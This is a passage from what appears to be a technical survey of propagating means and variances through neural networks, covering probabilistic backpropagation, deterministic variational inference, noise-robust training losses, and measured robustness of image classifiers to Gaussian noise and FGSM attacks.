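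m_new = m + v · ∂ln Z/∂m

v_new = v − v² · [(∂ln Z/∂m)² − 2 · ∂ln Z/∂v]

In the one-weight model from the start of this section, m = 0 and v = 1. If the first observation is y = 2, the derivatives are 1 and 0.25, so the new mean is 1 and the new variance is 0.5. This is the exact posterior. In a network the result is approximate, because Z comes from approximate propagation. The weight's variance sets the size of the step, so uncertain weights move further and the user doesn't have to choose a learning rate.

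Probabilistic backpropagation had the lowest error on six of ten regression datasets, compared with ordinary training and an earlier variational method that samples weights. Most of the networks had one hidden layer of 50 neurons. All three methods went through the data 40 times, but probabilistic backpropagation treats each repeated example as new evidence. In the one-weight model, using the same observation 40 times would reduce the variance to 0.024, while using it once would reduce it to 0.5. Hernández-Lobato and Adams acknowledge that too many passes can make the variances too small.

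The variances were still informative. In one experiment, the model started with 20 examples and was given nine more, chosen because its predictions for them had the largest variance. On a dataset about the hydrodynamics of yachts, this gave an average error of 4.1, compared with 5.4 when the nine were chosen at random.

### Deterministic variational inference

*Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wu, Nowozin and colleagues, 2018) keeps the ELBO but removes the sampling, so the gradients contain no noise from sampled weights. The method propagates a mean and a full covariance matrix to the output and averages the log-likelihood over the resulting Gaussian. For regression, this average has a closed form. The 2019 covariance formula discussed earlier comes from the published version of this paper.

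On seven of nine regression datasets, networks with one hidden layer had a higher test log-likelihood when trained with the deterministic method than when trained on ten weight samples per step. The two methods tied on one dataset, and the deterministic method was 0.01 lower on the other. Its gains were 0.35 and 0.21 on two datasets and at most 0.05 on the other five.

A diagonal version performed almost as well, always within 0.07 of the full method. It took about as long to run as a single weight sample, while the full version took as long as about 300. The small drop in performance, which Wu, Nowozin and colleagues call surprising, follows from the set-up. With a fixed input and independent weights, the hidden neurons of a network with one hidden layer are independent, so there are no covariances between them for the diagonal version to ignore. The result is therefore weak evidence about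 deeper networks.

The two variational methods also choose the prior differently. Blundell and colleagues found that learning the prior's parameters by gradient descent made results worse, because the prior quickly adapted to the poor weights at the start of training. So they fixed it in advance as a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian. Wu, Nowozin and colleagues instead compute one prior variance for each layer from the current weights, using a formula that limits how far it can adapt. This worked as well as or better than the best variance they could find by hand.

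Neither line of work settled how to handle deep networks. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) states that moment propagation has been competitive on benchmarks only in networks with one or two layers.

### One pass compared with sampling in 2026

Wieczorek and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using propagation only after training. They train large networks with IVON, an optimiser that uses sampled weights to learn a mean and a variance for each weight, with nearly the same compute as ordinary training. At test time, they replace repeated sampling with one diagonal pass. The pass uses the product formula, the activation and normalisation rules described earlier, and correction factors fitted on held-out data.

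The table compares three ways to use the same trained weights. The scores are again error rates averaged over all levels of withholding, so lower is better. NLVR2 tests reasoning about images, and VQAv2 tests answering questions about them.

| Benchmark and network | Mean weights only | Four weight samples | One propagated pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 6.26 | 6.49 | 6.18 |
| CIFAR-100, transformer | 2.42 | 2.32 | 2.16 |
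| CIFAR-10, small transformer | 5.84 | 6.14 | 5.52 |
| NLVR2, BEiT-3 | 5.61 | 5.55 | 5.24 |
| VQAv2, BEiT-3 | 7.67 | 7.76 | 7.57 |
| VQAv2, ViLT | 10.53 | 10.87 | 10.30 |

The propagated pass scored best on all six benchmarks and took 2.2 to 2.9 times as long as one weight sample. The benefit was clearest when the error rate had to be very low. At a limit of 0.5%, ViLT could answer 2.4% of the questions using only the mean weights, 10.5% with four samples and 10.8% with propagation.

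Four samples are a weak standard, though, because they scored worse than the mean weights alone on four of the six benchmarks. The table therefore doesn't show that propagation matches an average over many samples. On both VQAv2 networks, four samples gave confidence levels closer to the actual accuracy. The fitted corrections can also be large, with a factor for the variance of the logits above 100 for one network and below 0.1 for another. Because the final variances are partly fitted to data, their success doesn't mean that the uncorrected propagation was accurate.

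### Why uncertain weights do not describe noisy inputs

Blundell and colleagues describe uncertainty about the weights as uncertainty about which network is appropriate. An input perturbation instead changes what a single network receives. In the product formula, input noise contributes m_wᵀS_b m_w, which grows with the weights, while uncertainty about the weights contributes m_bᵀS_w m_b, which grows with the input values.

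If the weights of a 5 × 5 kernel all have variance σ², weight uncertainty gives the pre-activation no variance on a black patch, where every pixel is 0, and a variance of 25σ² on a white patch, where every pixel is 1. Independent pixel noise with variance τ² would add the same amount on both patches, τ² times the squared length of the weight vector.

More training data reduces only the uncertainty about the weights, not the effect of input noise. In the one-weight model, noise in a new input changes the output by w times the noise, no matter how precisely the data determine w.

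Weight uncertainty can still appear to detect input noise. Dera and colleagues treat the pixels of a test image as exact, even when they have added noise to it. One of the noise levels they used on MNIST was Gaussian noise with variance 0.1. In a black 5 × 5 patch, this raises the expected sum of squared pixels from 0 to 2.5 if pixel values are not clipped. If each weight has variance σ², the variance of the pre-activation rises from 0 to 2.5σ² on average. A clean, faint pattern with the same sum of squares would produce the same variance.

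The two kinds of noise also affect training differently. For a single linear layer with a squared-error loss, pixel noise adds τ² times the squared length of the weight vector to the expected loss, so training favors weights that make the output less sensitive to the pixels. Weight uncertainty adds σ² times the squared length of the input, which does not depend on the mean weights.

Random weights could still make a deep network more robust indirectly. The KL divergence penalises large mean weights, which tends to reduce sensitivity. Uncertain weights in early layers also add noise to the inputs of later layers, so training favours later layers that tolerate some variation. But neither effect depends on the size or direction of the pixel perturbations the network will face.

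The product formula can handle both kinds of uncertainty if the user knows the noise level and enters it as S_b at the first layer. Dera and colleagues left this noise out of the first layer for simplicity.

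## Using the propagated distribution in training

Distribution propagation can estimate how noise affects a trained network without changing its weights. Making the network less sensitive to noise requires including the propagated mean and variance in the training loss. Researchers have proposed several such losses, which treat the variance very differently. Some can decrease even when the output becomes more sensitive to noise.

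### The expected loss under noise

The most direct choice is the average loss over noisy inputs. For a network f, an input x with target t, a loss ℓ and random noise e, it is

expected loss = E[ℓ(f(x + e), t)]

where E stands for the average over the noise. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, write the full training objective as the loss on the clean input plus α times this average, where α sets the balance between the two.

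Noise augmentation estimates the average by sampling. Adding 20 noisy copies of every image makes the training set 21 times as large. Alfadly and colleagues object that images have so many pixels that a few copies cover little of the possible noise. They also object that strong noise lowers accuracy on clean images, because the network has to give the same answer for an image and a badly corrupted version of it.

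Replacing the samples with a formula would not remove the objection about clean accuracy, because that objection applies to the expected loss itself. The objection about the number of copies is weaker than it looks, because training can draw new noise each time an example comes up, which Bishop (1995) describes as the usual practice in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. One noisy copy per step then gives a gradient that is correct on average, however many pixels there are. But the gradient is noisy, so training may need more steps. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) had already noted this drawback in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*. They related noise training to a change in the slope of the sigmoid, much like the shrunken sigmoid input described earlier.

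*On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (Eftekhari and Papyan, 2025) still uses sampled noise. It introduces a normalisation layer that makes pre-activations more nearly Gaussian and then, during training, adds Gaussian noise with a size proportional to the average deviation within each channel. This amounts to estimating the expected loss under noise in the hidden layers. Replacing layer normalisation with this layer raised a vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy from 71.5% to 75.3%. The new layer both changes the distribution's shape and adds noise, so the comparison does not show how much the noise contributed.

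For a squared-error loss, the expected loss needs no sampling if propagation supplies the output's mean μ and variance v:

E[½(f(x + e) − t)²] = ½(μ − t)² + ½v

This formula holds for any output distribution, Gaussian or not. It adds the variance to the loss as a penalty, so making the output less sensitive to noise always helps. The expected cross-entropy has no such formula, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

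### The loss of the expected output

Alfadly and colleagues swap the order of the two operations. They average the network's outputs over the noise first and then compute the loss once:

loss of the expected output = ℓ(E[f(x + e)], t)

For a convex loss, this is never larger than the expected loss, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. A convex function lies on or above each of its tangents. Let z be the noisy output and z̄ its mean. The tangent at z̄ gives

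ℓ(z) ≥ ℓ(z̄) + ℓ′(z̄)(z − z̄)

Averaging both sides over the noise removes the last term, because z − z̄ averages to zero. This leaves E[ℓ(z)] ≥ ℓ(z̄). Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so the inequality applies to classifiers.

The expected loss can be much higher than the loss of the expected output. With two classes, let the gap be the true class's logit minus the rival's, so that the cross-entropy is ln(1 + exp(−gap)). If noise gives the gap a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the network misclassifies 16% of noisy inputs. The expected loss is 0.356, but the loss of the expected output is 0.127, the same as if the gap were always 2. Because the loss of the expected output is only a lower bound on the expected loss, training can reduce it while the expected loss stays high. Minimising an upper bound would guarantee progress on the expected loss.

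### Network moments and the one-pass approximation

To use this loss, Alfadly and colleagues needed the expected output. They started from Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem (2018), in *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input*, which gives formulas for network moments, meaning the output mean and variance of a network with one ReLU layer:

h(x) = B · ReLU(Ax + c₁) + c₂

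The mean follows directly from the formula for a single ReLU. It is B times the vector of ReLU means, plus c₂. The variance also needs the average product of every pair of ReLU outputs. For two pre-activations with means of zero, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, correlation ρ and covariance c = ρs₁s₂, this average is

[c · arcsin(ρ) + s₁s₂√(1 − ρ²)] / 2π + c/4

The proof uses an extension of Price's theorem, which turns derivatives with respect to a covariance into derivatives of the function inside the average. Differentiating the average product twice with respect to c differentiates each ReLU twice. The second derivative of a ReLU is an infinitely narrow spike at zero, so the result is the joint Gaussian density at (0, 0). Integrating this density twice over c recovers the average product. The two constants of integration come from the case c = 0, where the variables are independent.

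To handle deeper networks, Bibi and colleagues pick one ReLU layer and replace everything before it with one tangent and everything after it with another. This two-stage linearisation leaves a network with the form of h. They tested it on a LeNet trained on MNIST, using 75,000 noisy samples. For the logits of the digits 0 to 8, the sampled mean was within 10% of the computed mean, except for the 4 and the 5, where it was 58% and 70% of the computed value. The sampled variances were only 37% to 62% of the computed ones.

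The variances are poor partly because the formula assumes that pre-activations have means of zero. A pre-activation's mean affects the variance after the ReLU. Neurons A and B from the earlier two-layer example both have a variance of 1 before the ReLU, but 0.55 and 0.17 after it. Bibi and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that shifting a variable doesn't change its variance, but this holds only before the ReLU. In *Network Moments*, Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues (2020) later removed the assumption with a formula that works for any Gaussian input and contains an infinite series.

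Two-stage linearisation is too expensive for training, because A and B depend on the weights and the program would have to recompute them at every step. Alfadly and colleagues avoid this by always choosing the first ReLU layer. The method then takes five steps:

1. Pass the clean image through the first linear layer to get the mean m of each pre-activation.
2. Pass the pixel variances through the same layer with squared weights and no bias to get each variance s².
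3. Compute the mean ReLU outputs, mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s).
4. Send these means through the remaining layers as ordinary values and compute the loss.
5. Multiply this loss by α and add it to the loss on the clean image.

The first layer is linear, so steps 1 to 3 are exact for independent Gaussian pixel noise. Step 4 treats the remaining layers as linear around their mean input. A linear function's mean output is its value at the mean input, so an ordinary forward pass through these layers gives the mean output without computing B. The whole method adds roughly one forward pass.

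The noise affects this loss only through the shift in the mean at the first ReLU. The method ignores shifts at later ReLUs and does not compute an output variance. If no first-layer neuron is near its threshold, the extra pass gives the same result as the clean one.

Alfadly and colleagues trained with noise levels of up to 20, although pixel values run from 0 to 1. At such levels, s is much larger than m, and the formula in step 3 is close to m/2 + 0.4s. The first ReLU layer then acts almost like a linear one, and the rest of the network is not linear over noise of that size. They reported gains under random noise at these levels, but those gains can't come from an accurate estimate of the expected output.

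### Gaussian likelihood for regression

When a network predicts a number, the usual loss for a propagated Gaussian is the negative logarithm of the density it assigns to the target. Without constants, this is

(t − μ)²/v + ln v

This loss is the same one used to train a variance head, but v now comes from the input noise and the weights. When there are several outputs, Petersen and colleagues use the full covariance matrix, so the loss also accounts for correlated errors between outputs.

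On the optical-flow task described earlier, Gast and Roth used a heavier-tailed version based on the Laplace distribution. On clean Sintel frames, full propagation reached an average log-likelihood of −3.9, compared with −6.9 for a variance head and −7.1 for sampled dropout. The propagated variances therefore described the network's errors better.

A network can describe its errors better without becoming more robust. For a fixed error t − μ, the loss is lowest when v equals the squared error. Suppose the error is 0.5, the input noise has standard deviation 0.1, and the output's gradient with respect to the input has length 2. Under linearisation, v is (0.1 × 2)² = 0.04 and the loss is 3.0. If the gradient's length rises to 5, v becomes 0.25 and the loss falls to −0.4. Training with the likelihood therefore favours greater sensitivity wherever the squared error exceeds v. The expected squared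 error favours lower sensitivity, since the same change would raise it from 0.145 to 0.25.

Petersen and colleagues also combine propagation with a variance head by adding the two variances. The head can then account for errors that input noise doesn't explain, so the network doesn't need a steeper gradient. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the average width of the 95% prediction intervals was 0.55 with the head alone, 0.28 with propagation alone and 0.25 with both.

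### Pairwise probabilities for classification

For a classifier, the natural quantity is the probability that the true class has the largest logit under noise. No closed form exists for this when there are many Gaussian logits. Petersen and colleagues instead compare the true class with one rival at a time. If the two logits have means μ₁ and μ₂, variances v₁ and v₂, and covariance c, the true class beats the rival with probability

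Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(v₁ + v₂ − 2c))

They turn each of these probabilities into a loss and average over all the rivals.

The covariance matters because noise that raises both logits by the same amount doesn't change their order. If the means differ by 2, both variances are 4 and the covariance is 3, the probability that the logit with the higher mean is larger is 0.92. Ignoring the covariance gives 0.76.

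The table compares three losses for the two-class example with a mean gap of 2. The pairwise loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability.

| Standard deviation of the gap | Errors under noise | Expected cross-entropy | Cross-entropy of the expected output | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.183 | 0.127 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.356 | 0.127 | 0.173 |

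With many classes, the pairwise loss still gives an upper limit on the error rate. An error occurs only if at least one rival class outscores the true class, so its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities that each rival does so. Each of these probabilities is at most the negative logarithm of the probability that the true class outscores that rival. If the propagated distribution is accurate, the error rate is therefore at most the average loss times the number of rivals. This limit is loose. If one of nine rivals outscores the true class half the time and the others never do, the average loss is 0.077 and the limit is 69%, although the actual error rate is 50%.

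For Cauchy noise, with medians x₁ and x₂ and scales γ₁ and γ₂, the probability is

½ + arctan((x₁ − x₂)/(γ₁ + γ₂))/π

The Cauchy probability approaches 1 much more slowly than the Gaussian probability as the lead grows. A lead of three standard deviations gives a Gaussian probability of 0.999, but a lead of three times the scale parameter gives a Cauchy probability of only 0.90. Training with Cauchy noise therefore continues to increase the lead on examples where the Gaussian loss is already close to zero.

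### The Dirichlet output

Gast and Roth replace the softmax output with a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities, which has one positive parameter α_j for each class j. The mean probability of class j is α_j divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum concentrates the distribution around this mean.

A propagating network produces a mean and a variance v_j for each logit, which is twice as many numbers as a Dirichlet distribution needs. Gast and Roth put the mean logits through the softmax to get probabilities p_j and pool the variances into a single spread q:

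q = c₁ + c₂√(Σ_j p_j v_j)

α_j = p_j / q

The constant c₁ limits how concentrated the distribution can be, and c₂ sets how strongly the variances affect it. The pooling gives most weight to the variances of the most likely classes. It doesn't use covariances, so noise that shifts all the logits by the same amount raises q even though it doesn't change any prediction.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the Dirichlet density at the correct label. This density is defined only for lists in which every probability is positive, so Gast and Roth smooth the labels by 0.001. They chose this amount to make the networks as robust as possible without losing much accuracy, so some of the robustness they measured may come from tuning the labels. If the loss instead used the average probability of the correct class over the Dirichlet distribution, which is p_j, it would reduce to ordinary cross-entropy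 and the variances would have no effect.

The effect of the spread depends on how good the prediction is. The table gives the loss for two classes when the smoothed label assigns 0.999 to the true class. The loss can be negative because a density can exceed 1.

| Predicted probability of the true class | Loss with q = 0.1 | Loss with q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | −2.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | −2.19 | −3.90 |
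| 0.1 | 53.1 | 1.6 |

Low variance lowers the loss only when the prediction already matches the label closely. For a wrong prediction, raising the variance cuts the loss from 53 to under 2. Like the Gaussian likelihood, the Dirichlet output therefore trains the variance to reflect how wrong the network is, and reduces sensitivity to noise mainly on images the network classifies confidently.

### From output variance to the decision boundary

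The argument that such training also protects against attacks is clearest for the pairwise loss. Let D be the gap between the true class's logit and a rival's on the clean input, and let g be the gradient of this gap with respect to the input, with length ‖g‖. If every pixel has independent noise with standard deviation σ, linearisation gives the gap a standard deviation of σ‖g‖. The true class then beats the rival with probability

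Φ(D / (σ‖g‖))

An attacker closes the gap fastest by moving against the gradient. A step of length r in that direction reduces the gap by r‖g‖, so the gap reaches zero at r = D/‖g‖. To a first approximation, this r is the distance to the decision boundary, where the two classes tie. The probability is therefore Φ(r/σ), and training can raise it only by moving the boundary further from the input.

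Unlike the pairwise loss, ordinary cross-entropy changes when all the logits are scaled by the same factor. If D is 2 and ‖g‖ is 4, the boundary is 0.5 away. Doubling every logit doubles both D and ‖g‖, so the boundary stays where it is, but cross-entropy falls from 0.127 to 0.018.

For a linear classifier, the approximation is exact. If the boundary is 0.5 away and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in each dimension, 2.3% of draws cause an error. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical draw has length 13.9, about 28 times the distance to the boundary, but almost all of that length runs parallel to the boundary. The component perpendicular to it has a standard deviation of only 0.25. A classifier can therefore have a low error rate under noise that looks very strong and still be fooled by an adversarial perturbation that is hard to see.

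In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested whether real networks follow the linear rule. For each image, they found the noise level that causes a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. For their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, most images lay close to the line that a linear classifier would produce. Noise augmentation and adversarial training each increased both the tolerated noise level and the distance to the nearest error.

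Noise augmentation had the larger effect on the tolerated noise level, and adversarial training had the larger effect on the distance to the nearest error. If every boundary were flat, one quantity would determine the other and this difference could not arise. PGD can also miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than measured.

Ford and colleagues also apply the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which does not require a flat boundary. If noise of size σ causes errors at a rate below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within a distance d of an error, where d is the distance from the clean image at which a flat boundary would produce the same error rate. When σ is 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error. For d to reach 0.5, the error rate has to fall to about one in 3.5 million.

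The theorem shows that a network with many errors under noise must have errors close to most noisy images, so reducing errors under noise is necessary for robustness around those images. It does not show that this is sufficient, because it gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. A network with very few errors under noise can still have an error close to every image.

### Curved boundaries

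Suppose the only misclassified points near an image fill a ball of radius 1, and the closest is 0.5 from the image. With 3,072 pixels and a noise level of 0.25, nearly every noisy sample lands about 13.9 from the image, but the farthest point of the ball is only 2.5 away. Random noise therefore almost never lands in the ball, although an attacker can reach it with a perturbation of 0.5. Neither noise augmentation nor a perfectly accurate propagated distribution would reveal these errors.

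*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows that a deep network's decision boundary around a single image is flat in some directions and highly curved in others. In a slice of the input space along two random directions, the boundary is far from the image.

Fawzi and colleagues' proof of the √d rule requires the boundary to have very low curvature. For a random direction and a CIFAR-10 image, balls with a radius of at least 15,360 times the distance to the boundary must fit against it on either side. If the boundary is 0.5 away, the radius must be at least 7,680, but two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are never more than 55 apart, so the boundary would have to be practically flat across the whole space of images. Fawzi and colleagues found experimentally that real networks follow the rule closely anyway, so the condition is much stricter than necessary, but the evidence for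 the rule in real networks comes from these experiments rather than the proof.

Linearisation adds its own error because it uses only the slope at the clean image. Suppose the gap along some direction is 2 − 8u² after a step of length u. The slope at u = 0 is zero, so linearisation puts the boundary infinitely far away in that direction, but the gap reaches zero at u = 0.5.

### Vanishing gradients and the choice of noise level

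That example also shows how training can lower the loss without moving the boundary. As ‖g‖ approaches zero, the computed probability approaches 1 for any positive D. The network can do this by becoming flat in a small region around each training image and steep outside it. This flatness also leaves attackers without useful gradients, which can produce gradient masking. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can vanish in their models, and in their tests they counted an attack as successful whenever the gradient was zero for any pixel.

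For a misclassified image, D is negative, so a larger variance lowers the pairwise loss instead of raising it. If D is −2, doubling the gap's standard deviation from 1 to 2 lowers the loss from 3.8 to 1.8. The argument about boundary distance still holds, because a steeper gradient brings the boundary closer to an image on the wrong side. But all images share the same weights, so a steeper gradient for one image may make others less robust. Unlike the pairwise loss, the expected cross-entropy never falls when the variance grows and the mean gap stays the same.

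The noise level σ determines how far the loss pushes the decision boundary from the input. Once the boundary is five standard deviations away, noise causes an error in about three of every ten million draws, and the pairwise loss is almost zero. With a σ of 0.01, the level that Gast and Roth assume, this happens at a distance of 0.05. An attack that changes every CIFAR-10 pixel value by 0.01 has an L2 size of 0.55. For the loss to still be noticeable at that distance, σ has to be about 0.2, at which noise causes an error in 0.3% of draws.

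When σ is very large, the loss falls almost in proportion to r/σ, so moving an already distant boundary further away counts as much as correcting an error. In practice, researchers tune σ instead of setting it to the noise they expect. Petersen and colleagues trained separate networks with noise levels from a billionth to 10,000.

Because of the relations described earlier, Gaussian noise pushes the boundary away in L2 distance and Cauchy noise pushes it away in L-infinity distance, which most attacks use. The Cauchy formula above adds the scales of the two logits, which can overstate the scale of their difference and may make some images seem closer to the boundary than they are.

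### What diagonal propagation penalises

The boundary argument requires the variance of the gap to equal σ²‖g‖². Diagonal propagation doesn't compute this, even in a network with no nonlinear functions. Consider a linear network with one hidden layer, where input i reaches hidden neuron j through the weight V_ji, and hidden neuron j reaches the output through the weight w_j. The correct output variance is

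σ² Σ_i (Σ_j w_j V_ji)²

The inner sum runs over all paths from input i to the output and equals the derivative of the output with respect to that input. The diagonal rule squares each path before adding:

σ² Σ_i Σ_j w_j² V_ji²

When a neuron averages 100 copies of one variable, as in the earlier example, the diagonal variance is a hundredth of the correct variance. Training that penalises the diagonal variance can therefore reduce the loss by spreading the signal over many redundant neurons, without changing the derivative or the boundary.

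The reverse also happens. When two paths cancel, the diagonal variance is still positive, and penalising it wastes effort on sensitivity that doesn't exist.

The diagonal penalty is still related to the gradient, because the squared derivative is at most the number of paths times the sum of the squared path products. Driving the diagonal variance to zero would therefore drive the gradient to zero too. But in a network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, about 4.3 billion paths connect each input to each output, so this bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

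Petersen and colleagues saw a consequence of this when they trained a network of this shape with diagonal linearisation and introduced the noise at different layers. The best starting noise level was larger when the noise had to pass through more layers. They explain that the computed variance shrinks at every layer, so a deep network needs more input noise to leave a useful variance at the output. A larger σ can correct the overall size of the variance, but it can't restore the difference between paths that add up and paths that cancel.

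### Noise training as a smoothness penalty

Long before these losses, Bishop had worked out what small input noise does to training. Take a network with one output y(x) and a squared-error loss. With small noise e, a Taylor expansion gives

y(x + e) ≈ y(x) + g·e + ½eᵀHe

where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. Substituting this into ½(y − t)² and averaging over independent noise with variance σ² gives

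½(y − t)² + ½σ²‖g‖² + ½σ²(y − t) · tr(H)

The term with second derivatives is awkward, because it can be negative without limit. (Bishop prints it with half this coefficient, a slip that doesn't affect the result.) Bishop's main point is that it disappears. At the minimum of the loss, a sufficiently flexible network outputs the average target for each input, up to a difference of order σ². Averaged over the targets, y − t is then of order σ², and the whole term is of order σ⁴. What remains is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the squared gradient, known as a Tikhonov regulariser:

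½(y − t)² + ½σ²‖g‖²

Linearisation gives the output a variance of σ²‖g‖², so Bishop's penalty is half the propagated variance. For small noise and a squared-error loss, noise augmentation and training on the linearised mean and variance therefore have the same minimum. Propagation may reach this minimum with less noisy gradients, but the resulting network is no more robust. Any other difference between the two methods must come from larger noise, a different loss or errors in the propagation.

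For cross-entropy with two classes, the same steps give a penalty of ½σ²p(1 − p)‖g‖², where p is the probability of one class and g is the gradient of the difference between the logits. The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so training with noise smooths the network much more where its predictions are uncertain than where they are confident.

For small noise, this penalty also approximately equals the difference between the expected loss and the loss of the expected output. In the earlier example with a mean gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is 0.052 and the true difference is 0.056. Alfadly and colleagues use a loss that omits the penalty and keeps only the second-derivative term, which disappears at the minimum. With small noise, their method should therefore have almost no effect on a flexible network that fits its data. The gains they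 report must depend on larger noise or on networks that have not reached this minimum.

Bishop's result requires small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to fit the average target. Under these conditions, a third option is to train without noise and then correct the weights by a formula. In the companion report *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, Bishop (1995) argued that an explicit penalty should be the method of choice for most practical applications, ahead of training with noise. To show that distribution propagation adds robustness, a comparison therefore needs to include noise augmentation at the same noise level and a direct penalty on the gradient, as well as ordinary training.

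## Measured accuracy under noise and attack

In tests on digits, photographs, radar images and brain scans, networks trained with distribution propagation have stayed more accurate than ordinary networks under both random noise and attack. Only Alfadly and colleagues included noise augmentation as a baseline, so the other tests don't show whether it would have worked as well.

### Handwritten digits

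The largest gains come from one group at Rowan University in New Jersey, which trains networks with random weights. In 2019, Dera and colleagues used linearisation. In 2021, they added sigma points, and Carannante and colleagues drew random samples at each activation. All three papers use the same small MNIST network, with one convolutional layer of 32 kernels, a ReLU, a max-pooling layer and a fully connected layer.

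The random noise is Gaussian with a variance of 0.1 to 0.3 per pixel, which is a standard deviation of 0.32 to 0.55. The attack is a targeted form of FGSM. The attacker picks an answer, here the digit 3, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the loss for that answer:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇L₃(x))

where L₃ is the loss with 3 as the label. The attacker aims at 3 even when another wrong answer would be easier to reach, so this attack is generally weaker than one that accepts any error.

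The ensemble results below are from Carannante and colleagues, and the rest are from the 2021 paper by Dera and colleagues.

| MNIST test | Ensemble | Sigma points | Linearised | Bayes by Backprop | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97% | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Gaussian, variance 0.1 | 95% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 86.4% | 79.6% |
| Gaussian, variance 0.2 | 86% | 86.7% | 84.6% | 76.7% | 70.5% |
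| Gaussian, variance 0.3 | – | 74.8% | 73.4% | 63.8% | 55.9% |
| Attack, ε = 0.1 | 95% | 97.5% | 96.6% | 91.5% | 58.7% |
| Attack, ε = 0.2 | 83% | 84.9% | 84.4% | 45.9% | 14.7% |
| Attack, ε = 0.3 | – | 66.1% | 51.6% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

At a noise variance of 0.2, Carannante and colleagues report 86% accuracy for the ensemble method and 70% for the ordinary network. Under the attack with ε = 0.2, they report 83% and 14%. The attack tries to make the network classify every image as a 3, which is the right answer for about a tenth of the test images. The ordinary network's 14% accuracy therefore means that it misclassified nearly all the other images. None of the propagating networks lost accuracy on clean images.

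The three papers don't replicate each other. The 2019 paper gives twelve accuracies under noise or attack for Bayes by Backprop and the ordinary network, and all twelve equal the 2021 figures with the decimals cut off. Carannante and colleagues report eight of the same numbers. The group therefore probably measured these baselines once and reused the results. None of the papers states how many networks the group trained for each figure, so the effect of chance in training on the results is unknown.

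It is also unclear which part of the method helps. The linearised network's lead of 14 points at a noise variance of 0.2 must come from its mean weights, as explained earlier, but its training differs from ordinary training in other ways besides propagation. The KL term shrinks the weights, and the loss treats the correct label as a Gaussian observation centred on the softmax output instead of using cross-entropy. Bayes by Backprop, which has random weights and a KL term but no propagation, reached 76.7% at this noise level, compared with 70.5% for the ordinary network. Some of the gain may therefore come from something other than propagation.

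A network trained on noisy images like those in the test might have closed the gap under random noise. It seems less likely to have closed the gap under attack, because Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on noisy digits barely reduced the errors that FGSM caused.

### Colour photographs

The CIFAR-10 test used six convolutional layers with ELU activations, which resemble the ReLU but curve smoothly towards a fixed negative value. The baselines were Bayes-CNN, which samples random convolutional weights, and MC dropout, which keeps dropout on at test time. They did not include an ordinary network or a noise-augmented one.

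Carannante and colleagues tested one noise level, with a standard deviation of about 0.017, and one attack of the same nominal size with "cat" as the target. The ensemble method scored 86% on clean images, 85% under noise and 82% under attack. Bayes-CNN scored 85%, 77% and 68%, and the dropout network 86%, 75% and 52%. In 2021, Dera and colleagues trained more accurate networks and tested three levels:

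| CIFAR-10 test | Sigma points | Linearised | Bayes-CNN | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.5% | 91.8% | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| Gaussian, deviation 0.003 | 92.3% | 91.4% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| Gaussian, deviation 0.017 | 91.9% | 90.9% | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| Gaussian, deviation 0.033 | 90.1% | 89.1% | 85.2% | 86.0% |
| Attack, ε = 0.003 | 88.2% | 88.1% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Attack, ε = 0.017 | 85.4% | 82.3% | 69.1% | 53.0% |
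| Attack, ε = 0.033 | 76.5% | 67.7% | 42.2% | 33.0% |

Random noise lowers the baselines' accuracy in an unusual pattern. Noise with a deviation of 0.003 lowered Bayes-CNN's accuracy by 5.1 points, although that deviation is less than one of the 256 brightness levels in a digital image if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Noise ten times as strong lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points more. Sensitivity to noise alone would normally produce a small loss at first and a larger one as the noise increased. A difference in how the researchers processed clean and noisy images could cause the large initial drop, but Dera and colleagues don't discuss it.

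The baselines also vary between papers. At the same nominal noise level, the dropout network lost 11 points in one paper and 4 in the other, so the propagating networks' lead over it was 10 points for the ensemble method but only about 4 or 5 for the other two. The lead under attack is much larger and less likely to depend on such details.

MC dropout is an easy baseline to beat on clean accuracy. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, 2026) compared seven ways of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10, and MC dropout had the lowest clean accuracy, 93.5%. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks gave the highest, 94.9%, and the paper's own method reached 94.6%.

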